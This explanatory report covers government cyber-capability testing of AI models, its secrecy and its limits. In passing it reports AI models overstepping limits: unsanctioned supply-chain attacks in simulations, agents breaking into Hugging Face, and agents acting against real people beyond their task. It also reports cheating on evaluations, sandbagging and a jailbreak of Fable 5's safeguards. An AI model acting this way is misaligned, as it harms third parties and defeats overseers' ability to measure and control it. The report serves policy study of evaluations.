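# What voluntary government cyber evaluations can reveal about offensive AI capability

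## What are voluntary government cyber evaluations, and what would count as a warning?

A government cyber evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to gain access or cause damage. Specialists call this ability offensive cyber capability. Public bodies in Britain and the United States run these tests and build many of them themselves. The evaluations are voluntary in that companies choose to submit most of the models.

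The governments want to learn, before a model spreads, whether it can carry out an attack by itself. Skilled attackers are scarce and work at human speed, whereas anyone with enough computers can run a capable model in many copies at once. While a model sits on its developer's own servers, the developer can watch how people use it, ban those who abuse it and, if need be, withdraw it. A developer who publishes the model for download gives up those options permanently, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

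AI models' offensive cyber abilities have grown quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in early 2023 the best models succeeded about half the time at cyber tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they succeeded about as often at tasks that would take an expert over an hour. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing.

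### Basic terms

An agent is an AI model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself. A programming agent, for instance, might read a bug report, edit the faulty program, run it, and try again until it works. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. A simple scaffold might run each of the model's commands on a computer and return the output to the model.

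Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Because a long task can use many tokens, testers set a token budget, which caps how many a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its shorter tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks, where a full run with one of Anthropic's Opus models cost about $85.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what it should not, such as one that makes a web page show one customer another customer's bills. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability, such as a program that uses a flaw in a web browser to run an intruder's code on someone else's machine. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

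Two kinds of test come up often. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the player must recover a hidden string of text called the flag. For example, the player might have to decrypt a badly encrypted file that contains the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt an attack from beginning to end. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

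An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. An example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. People can use a closed model, such as GPT-5.5, only through its developer.

### The three testing bodies

AISI is a British government organisation set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its cyber work is based on several cyber ranges and a suite of 96 short tasks. The easiest tasks suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest call for ten years' experience. AISI publishes results for named models and studies of its own methods, and in 2026 it published a report on an incident during its testing. It withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot rerun all of the tests.

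The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the US government's unclassified AI testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which lists vulnerability research and exploit development among the skills CAISI examines. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. Its web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a change that follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Most of its published evaluations still carry the initials CAISI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier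 AI National Security Testing*. Only a fraction of that work is public. The model assessments that NIST lists from after June 2026 are all of Chinese models.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the main American agency for intercepting foreign communications and for cyber operations. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives it a role in AI testing. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. The tests behind that decision are also classified. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but makes no provision for telling the public. The NSA uses these models as well as assessing them. It has been trying out a version of Mythos to probe American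 military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting that appears in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

### What "voluntary" means

Developers choose whether to give government evaluators access to their models. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and CAISI signs a separate agreement with each company. The newer American framework, which was complete by early August 2026 (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), is also voluntary.

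The developer's agreement can let a government test a model earlier and with fewer safeguards. Only the developer can hand over a model before release, and the American framework allows the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. Closed models usually come with safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, so a tester using an ordinary account could easily mistake a refusal for an inability. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a Chinese model with American closed models whose system-level safeguards were off, because the testers wanted to know the most that each model could do.

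Open-weight models are different because a government can download and test them without asking anyone. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way and finished on July 8, 22 days after the model's release (CAISI, 2026). The drawback is that everyone else could also download the model by then.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an intermediate case. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment on July 23, which left about four days to prepare for the open-weight version. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. Government institutes can test a model without the developer's help, but their results tend to be late or incomplete.

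### Capability, propensity and harm

An AI model's capability is what it can do when someone directs it to and equips it properly. Its propensity is how likely it is to do that thing unasked or against its instructions. Harm is the damage that follows. For example, a locksmith can open most front doors, but whether the locksmith would break into a house is a separate question, and whether anything goes missing depends on the alarm, the neighbours and what is in the house.

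Government cyber evaluations mainly measure capability. The testers tell the model to attack a target they have built and see how far it gets. After Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks autonomously "when directed to do so and given initial network access". This leaves open whether the model would attack a network on its own initiative.

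Testing propensity requires a different design, in which testers give the model an ordinary task and watch whether it oversteps. AISI also runs these tests, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or suppliers the victim relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A capability score could not have revealed this, because two equally skilled models may differ greatly in how readily they misuse their skill.

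It is even harder to infer harm from these results. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a route through it. Real networks vary on all three points. Harm also depends on who has the model. A software company can use the same skill as an attacker to find a flaw and repair it, so a jump in capability can reduce damage if defenders find flaws first. AISI acknowledges that its evaluations do not capture every factor that contributes to real-world impact, and says readers should not take its trends report as a forecast.

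Evaluations concentrate on capability, even though it is far from what people care about, mostly because showing that a model lacks it would rule out the danger. If a model cannot carry out an attack, a criminal cannot use it to do so, and it cannot do so on its own. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing in this way that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. Once a model has the ability, a developer can no longer make that argument, and safety depends on other things. Where the danger is a criminal user, it depends on whether the safeguards hold, and the model's own propensity to attack matters little because the user supplies the intent. That propensity matters a great deal where the danger is an agent acting without orders.

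### What a useful warning requires

A high score counts as a warning only if somebody learns something true from it about a real danger while there is still time to act. That involves several requirements, and a testing programme can meet some of them while failing others.

First, the test has to measure something that matters. A capture-the-flag puzzle isolates one skill, whereas an intruder in a company's network needs many skills in sequence and has to keep a plan going for hours. On short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, but on cyber ranges, which simulate networks, it only matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also cannot tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of its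 plan.

The test must also avoid missing an ability the model has. Elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, is never finished, because a better scaffold or a larger token budget might have turned a failure into a success. AISI accepts that it may generally underestimate models' maximum ability. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. By the end of 2025, AISI had detected no spontaneous sandbagging, though it had confirmed that models can sandbag when instructed to.

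The opposite error is to credit a model with an ability it does not have. The answers may have been in its training data (contamination), or it may have reached the goal by a forbidden shortcut (cheating). In July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When neither has happened, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure, because it shows that the model can break into the simulated network. A failure shows only that the model did not break in with that scaffold, budget and number of attempts. Officials therefore have less reason to be reassured by a low score than to be alarmed by a high one.

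The timing of a result also matters. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or expect a capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. During that period, defenders can repair software and governments can tighten rules. AISI estimated in 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, a result published on the day a closed model is released gives defenders a few months before similar capability is available without that model's safeguards, and each week that testing delays the result leaves them less time. AISI does not claim that the lag will hold, and in particular does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the jumps of April 2026.

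Voluntary evaluations can't warn of a dangerous model that its developer doesn't submit. The absence of a warning may mean that no model has crossed the threshold, or that a developer chose not to submit one that has. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing which models each developer has submitted. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but Defense One noted that he did not name the companies involved or disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased system.

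Finally, the result has to reach someone who can act on it, which depends partly on how much is kept secret. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the new executive order into effect. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute the repairs, so a water company can install a repair without seeing the score that prompted it. Without the score, though, the company would have a harder time deciding how urgently to spend money on its defences.

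Evaluation results can also fail to reach the right officials within government. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. One White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Even an official who receives a clear result in time may be able to do little more than call the developer, because the White House order authorises no licence or permit that the government could withhold.

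## How does the American scheme work, and how much of it is secret?

The American scheme comes from Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The White House gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capability and design a voluntary framework for developers to submit models. Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role.

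### Section 3, step by step

The agencies first write the classified tests and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The order then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director (the White House official in charge of cyber policy), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. It is unclear which determination this means, because the previous sentence covers testing models, setting the threshold and sharing assessments. Senator Budd's office read it as the power to decide when to share assessments with researchers. Defense One and most other commentators think the director decides which models are covered. On that reading, the final say belongs to an intelligence agency and not, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out, to a civilian body such as NIST.

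A developer can ask the government whether the scheme will cover a model still in development. If it will, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the model goes to a chosen group of trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. For example, a company might give a model to the government on March 1, to selected banks and power companies on March 31, and to everyone in May. A draft from May 2026 had allowed 90 days. The government dropped that window over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive with China, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites the Council on Foreign Relations. The change left testers with up to two months less to repeat failed runs or try better scaffolds.

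The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Under the order, this early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for who qualifies. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". In principle, a small hospital could use a covered model to look for security flaws in its own systems before criminals had equally capable tools.

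Under the last paragraph of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not affect any powers officials have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer who thought officials had kept a model too long could not use the order to sue.

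### What the White House finished in August

On August 3 the White House said it had completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The order classifies the tests but not the framework, so many observers had expected the framework to be public. A White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

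Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which draws on people briefed on meetings at the White House on August 4. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but it doesn't make clear what either criterion means. It leaves out open-weight models. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several parts of the administration take part.

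Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, including the safeguards. But by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them internally. A review just before release would come too late to prevent such an accident. The framework also lacks a process for companies to report these incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

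Even the companies taking part have little information about the scheme. They commented on a draft, but officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version, so the companies are working largely from memory. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounts to telling developers that they will know when they are making one. But under the order, the NSA applies a specific threshold. A developer deciding whether to come forward seems to have only the vague definition, and may learn the precise one afterwards, if at all.

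Companies that officials did not invite know even less. The news site Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, but said companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about opting in. Smaller developers also have a commercial worry, as critics quoted by Nolan (2026) in Fortune fear that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Allied governments also know little. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners. Britain did not answer Axios' questions, although AISI tests many of the same models.

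The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right was by then calling for its release.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit organisation, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued them on September 1. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group wants the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they agreed to, and the criteria for giving or refusing access to models. The case is therefore about whether the government can keep its procedures secret. The request does not cover the classified tests or threshold, so a win for Protect Democracy would not make any test questions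 public.

The group asked for a quick decision because the records soon become less useful. Every new model may go through a review under rules the public cannot see, and the next model may arrive within weeks. Congress also had to decide whether to renew legal protections for companies that share information, which were due to expire on September 30. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July, relies on those protections.

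The complaint also says that secrecy could hinder safety research. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR had published detailed accounts of it. Researchers trying to prevent a similar break-in can read those accounts, but they can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure. They may duplicate work that officials have already done, or wrongly assume that officials are checking for something.

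The lawsuit has revealed very little so far. By mid-September the White House science office had handed over 132 pages, with nearly everything of interest blacked out, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who received a copy. The pages did show that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of the pages. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. The government has since declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

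### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

The clearest public case of the American government stopping a model took place before the framework existed. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

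On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy says this happened within ninety minutes, and that the government had never before used this export-control authority to control access to an AI model.

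According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tried the same cases on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the Amazon report exposed a gap in the safeguards but did not show that Fable 5 could do anything new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and it is hard to check against the government's view because the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

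Researchers at a private company raised the alarm, and government testing played no visible part in the withdrawal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials and AISI had helped to test the model's safeguards before launch. Together with private testers and Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on it, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The classified cyber benchmark was not due for another seven weeks.

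Testing played a part in the model's return. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that praise includes the old safeguards, the government's own testers may not have shared the alarm that led to the model being taken offline.

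*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Because CAISI was testing safeguards throughout, the episode is weak evidence about whether capability tests give good warning. But it shows that officials will act on a finding from outside their own tests, and can do so within days.

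### The NSA's reported interventions

The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all the models," but Defense One points out that this could mean several things. The agency might use a model through the developer's own service, run a copy inside a government system, or use a model to test the security of classified networks. All of these differ from checking whether a model is too dangerous to release.

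The agency is also a customer for the models it assesses. A national security directive from June required intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's export controls. An agency whose own staff use the models knows a great deal about what they can do. But its interests are mixed, because it might want a model with strong hacking skills for its own work and also want to keep that model from everybody else. Outsiders would struggle to tell which of these motives was behind a decision to delay a release.

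VandeHei (2026) makes the strongest claim about the agency's influence in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, which Axios published on December 6. The article reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". It doesn't name the models, so Fable 5 may or may not be one of them. It also doesn't say when this happened or explain what it means to reject a model under an order that rules out licensing. Officials may have asked the developers to hold back, or they may have threatened to use other powers.

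If the report is accurate, American reviews have changed what companies release, which the public record had not previously shown. That would answer the concern that officials who get a clear warning can do little more than contact the developer. But outsiders don't know which models were involved or what the NSA's reasons were, so they can't tell whether it stopped something dangerous or delayed a harmless product.

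VandeHei also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether they all did. Officials learned of this danger from the companies rather than from a government test. A good relationship with developers may sometimes be more useful than a good benchmark, especially when nobody has thought to write a test for the dangerous ability.

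### How voluntary is it in practice?

The order does not require anyone to submit a model. But Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order tells the agency to run its classified benchmarking regardless. A developer that declines to take part can't stop the NSA from testing a model already on the market. The NSA still needs the developer's help to test an unreleased closed model, so developers have the most freedom to refuse before release, when a warning would be most useful.

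In practice, refusing may leave a developer worse off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, and the company ended up under a compulsory order. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Protect Democracy believes that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to do this in late June. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly in July. Other developers could easily conclude that agreeing is safer.

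The government is also a large customer. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on some military uses. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public during the Fable dispute, and that investors would not welcome the risk of the government switching off the company's products.

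Pressure alone does not explain Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. It also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. In June it complained that the directive met neither condition. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research. It is impossible to say how much of this it would have offered without pressure.

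The scheme is probably best described as legally voluntary but somewhat less so in practice. More developers are likely to take part than in a purely optional scheme, which helps it as a source of warnings. But a company that fears a sudden ban has a reason to be careful about what it tells the government. The companies' disclosures about encryption suggest that this fear had not silenced them by late 2026.

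### The case for and against classified tests

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Keeping them off the internet makes it less likely that models have trained on them. A detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out would also help criminals decide what to try. If the threshold were public, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it. And the NSA knows things about real attacks that it would never put in a public test, so a classified benchmark could be more realistic than an open one.

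Secrecy also fits the government's wider aim. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in a speech reported by CyberScoop that the United States and its allies are "buying time for our systems to become more secure". He wants to repair those systems while keeping the technology away from adversaries.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the work. They can't see whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether a model passed by cheating, or whether a model that failed had enough attempts and a decent scaffold. Such mistakes are fairly common even in published evaluations, where many people can look for them. Only a few people with security clearances can check a classified evaluation, and some of them wrote the test. A mistake could lead the government to hold back a safe model for a month, or to let a dangerous one through, believing it is safe.

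But these arguments are about the tests, and the White House has kept much more secret. AISI publishes scores while withholding its riskiest tasks. A writer in Tech Policy Press suggests another compromise, modeled on the export rules for computer chips, which use public measures such as processor speed to determine which chips need attention. For AI, officials could keep their tests classified but publish a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Publishing the framework's procedures would not leak any answers into training data. There may be other reasons to withhold parts of the framework, such as protecting the companies' trade secrets, but those would more easily justify blacking out some passages than withholding the whole document.

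Whether to publish results is a harder question. Announcing that a specific unreleased model can break into company networks would show spies which model to steal, but it would also help defenders decide how urgently to act. Under the order, the government informs people selectively, through trusted partners and the clearinghouse, which protects the organisations on the list but does much less for the rest.

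However, withholding findings about open-weight models has little benefit, because attackers can already download the models. Senator Budd's office says that by publishing the security weaknesses of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, CAISI let businesses avoid them.

### Should one agency write the test and judge the result?

The NSA's director helps set the standard for covered frontier models and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, says in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch errors. It thinks the arrangement makes the scheme less credible even if the NSA does its job well.

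The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research centres, independently run laboratories that work for the government under long-term agreements. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

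The order's requirement that the director consult three other officials is a weak answer to the criticism, because they all serve in the same administration and none of them has to rerun a test. A better defence is that the NSA, as VandeHei writes, is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models properly. If so, it makes sense for the NSA to lead, but a laboratory outside the agencies could still give a second opinion.

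The federation accepts that the proposal's extra assessor would add time and expense, and a few extra days matter when the whole window is 30 days. The research centres would be independent of developers but less so of the government, since they rely on the Defense Department for work and the NSA is part of that department. The centres could catch the NSA's mistakes, but they would be handling classified material, so the public would learn no more than it does now.

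CAISI could in theory provide a second opinion from inside the government, since it has its own tests and long experience with the same developers, but its independence is now in some doubt. In November 2026 its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). Two of the three officials whom the NSA's director must consult, the National Cyber Director and the science adviser, also work in the White House. CAISI's opinion would be worth less if its staff answered to the White House too.

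## What does a capture-the-flag test measure?

Capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking contests in which teams of people compete to solve the most puzzles. Universities, security companies, governments and dedicated clubs host them, according to Zhang, Perry and colleagues' *Cybench* (2024). The puzzles commonly cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its original code) and forensics (working out what happened on a computer from the traces left behind). Teachers also use them to train students and assess their skills.

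### Why evaluators use the format

AI evaluators like capture-the-flag tasks because a computer can mark them. The flag is usually a random string, so a model is very unlikely to guess it, and a simple program can check the answer. Models often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers need many attempts to measure a model's success rate. In December 2024 US AISI, as CAISI was then called, and UK AISI reported on a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In the American half, five models each made ten attempts at each of 40 tasks. Experts would have needed a very long time to judge those 2,000 attempts by hand.

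Each task also runs in its own virtual environment. Testers can reset it to give the next model the same puzzle, and a model that breaks something inside it does no real damage. But this protection only works if the environment stays closed. In 2026 AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, since a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most evaluation work by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

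Evaluators can use human contestants' solve times to judge roughly how hard each puzzle is. If the fastest team needed four minutes for one puzzle and six hours for another, testers have a rough idea of how much skill a model shows by solving the second.

In one of the beginner's puzzles that US AISI and UK AISI describe, the model has to work out what a small program does from code that somebody has deliberately made hard to read. UK AISI rated this puzzle as suitable for a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer who knows little about security. Its instructions for most tasks are very short. In one example, UK AISI gives the model the address where the flag is and asks it to find the flag.

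### Cybench

Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles that researchers at Stanford University published in August 2024. The puzzles come from four professional-level contests: Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. Earlier public collections had used contests for school and university students. All the puzzles date from 2022 to 2024, which lowered the chance that published solutions were in models' training data. Many old contest puzzles no longer run properly, so the researchers wrote a working solution to each of the 40 to check that it could still be solved.

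Zhang and colleagues measured each puzzle's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. When they tested eight models in 2024, none could solve a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, unless the researchers broke it into smaller questions. The models succeeded in most of their attempts at the quicker puzzles.

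The fastest time is a convenient but rough measure. The clock starts when the contest does, so a team that spends its first hour on other puzzles will seem slow on the next one. Teams also differ in size, and the figure for one of the four contests includes only the top eight teams. The time also comes from the best team on that puzzle, so an ordinary security professional might need much longer.

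### The joint test of o1

The American institute ran o1 on Cybench. The model could send up to 100 messages per attempt, each with one command or other tool call. Given ten attempts at each of the 40 puzzles, o1 solved 18 (45%) at least once. The best of the four older models solved 14 (35%). The five models solved some puzzles that had taken the fastest human team up to 75 minutes, but none of the 16 that had taken longer.

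Below that limit, the time people needed was a less reliable guide to whether a model would succeed. Every model failed a cryptography puzzle that people had solved in 29 minutes, but o1 solved another, which had taken people 42 minutes, in all ten of its attempts.

Specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the attempts with the institute's staff. They gave opinions on how hard and realistic the puzzles were and on what the models' strengths might mean for real attacks. The NSA was therefore helping to assess unreleased models about 18 months before Executive Order 14409 gave it a formal role.

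The British institute used its own set of 47 tasks. Experts inside and outside the institute wrote 32 of them privately, and the other 15 came from a public contest. On these tasks, o1 was no better than existing models. It solved 79% of the beginner tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 90% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the next level, Claude solved 46%, while the report gives o1's score as 46% in its summary but 36% in its detailed results.

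So o1 looked like a step forward in one country's test but not in the other's. The mix of puzzles probably explains much of this difference. Three of the four Cybench puzzles that separated o1 from the next-best models were in cryptography, and without them its lead would have been one puzzle. A total score can hide this kind of uneven improvement, so it helps to know which tasks a model can newly solve.

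### AISI's task suite

AISI roughly doubled its collection of tasks after the o1 test. It had 95 by spring 2026 and later used 96. It developed the advanced tasks with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The advanced tasks include building exploits for several kinds of memory flaw and analysing disguised malicious software.

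The suite has four levels, based on how much experience a person would typically need. For some comparisons, AISI uses a set of 70 tasks:

| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with about 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
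| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

The levels depend partly on judgement. For the o1 test, the people who wrote or adapted each task proposed its level, and a researcher at the institute checked the ratings for consistency. AISI has since timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains.

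In 2024 the British scale had two levels above "expert", for the skills of moderately resourced and well-resourced states, but no tasks at either level. US AISI and UK AISI said that automated tests for these levels are inherently difficult to write because such attackers are so sophisticated and have so many resources. Even a perfect score on the expert tasks would therefore not show that a model could match a government's best hackers.

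### How models have scored

In late 2023, models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. By 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time, according to AISI. Since at least February 2026, the leading models have solved all the basic tasks.

Progress on the expert tasks started later and was faster. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI then compared it with other models and published these expert-level scores:

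| Model | Success rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had outperformed Mythos on capture-the-flag tasks, but The Decoder noted that the gap was within the margin of error. The four models' success rates are all consistent with 105 attempts per model, five at each of 21 tasks. If AISI calculated them this way, GPT-5.5 succeeded only three more times than Mythos. The gap between these two models and the two older ones is much harder to attribute to chance.

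It is unclear why the score for Mythos fell from 73% to 68.6%. With 105 attempts, the fall would amount to about five fewer successes. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both give the lower figure without explaining the change. It seems more likely that AISI changed some of the tasks, or ran the test again and got slightly different results, than that it switched to a newer version of Mythos Preview, which should have raised the score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the later of the two versions as much stronger, and AISI also got better results from a newer version than from the one in its first report.

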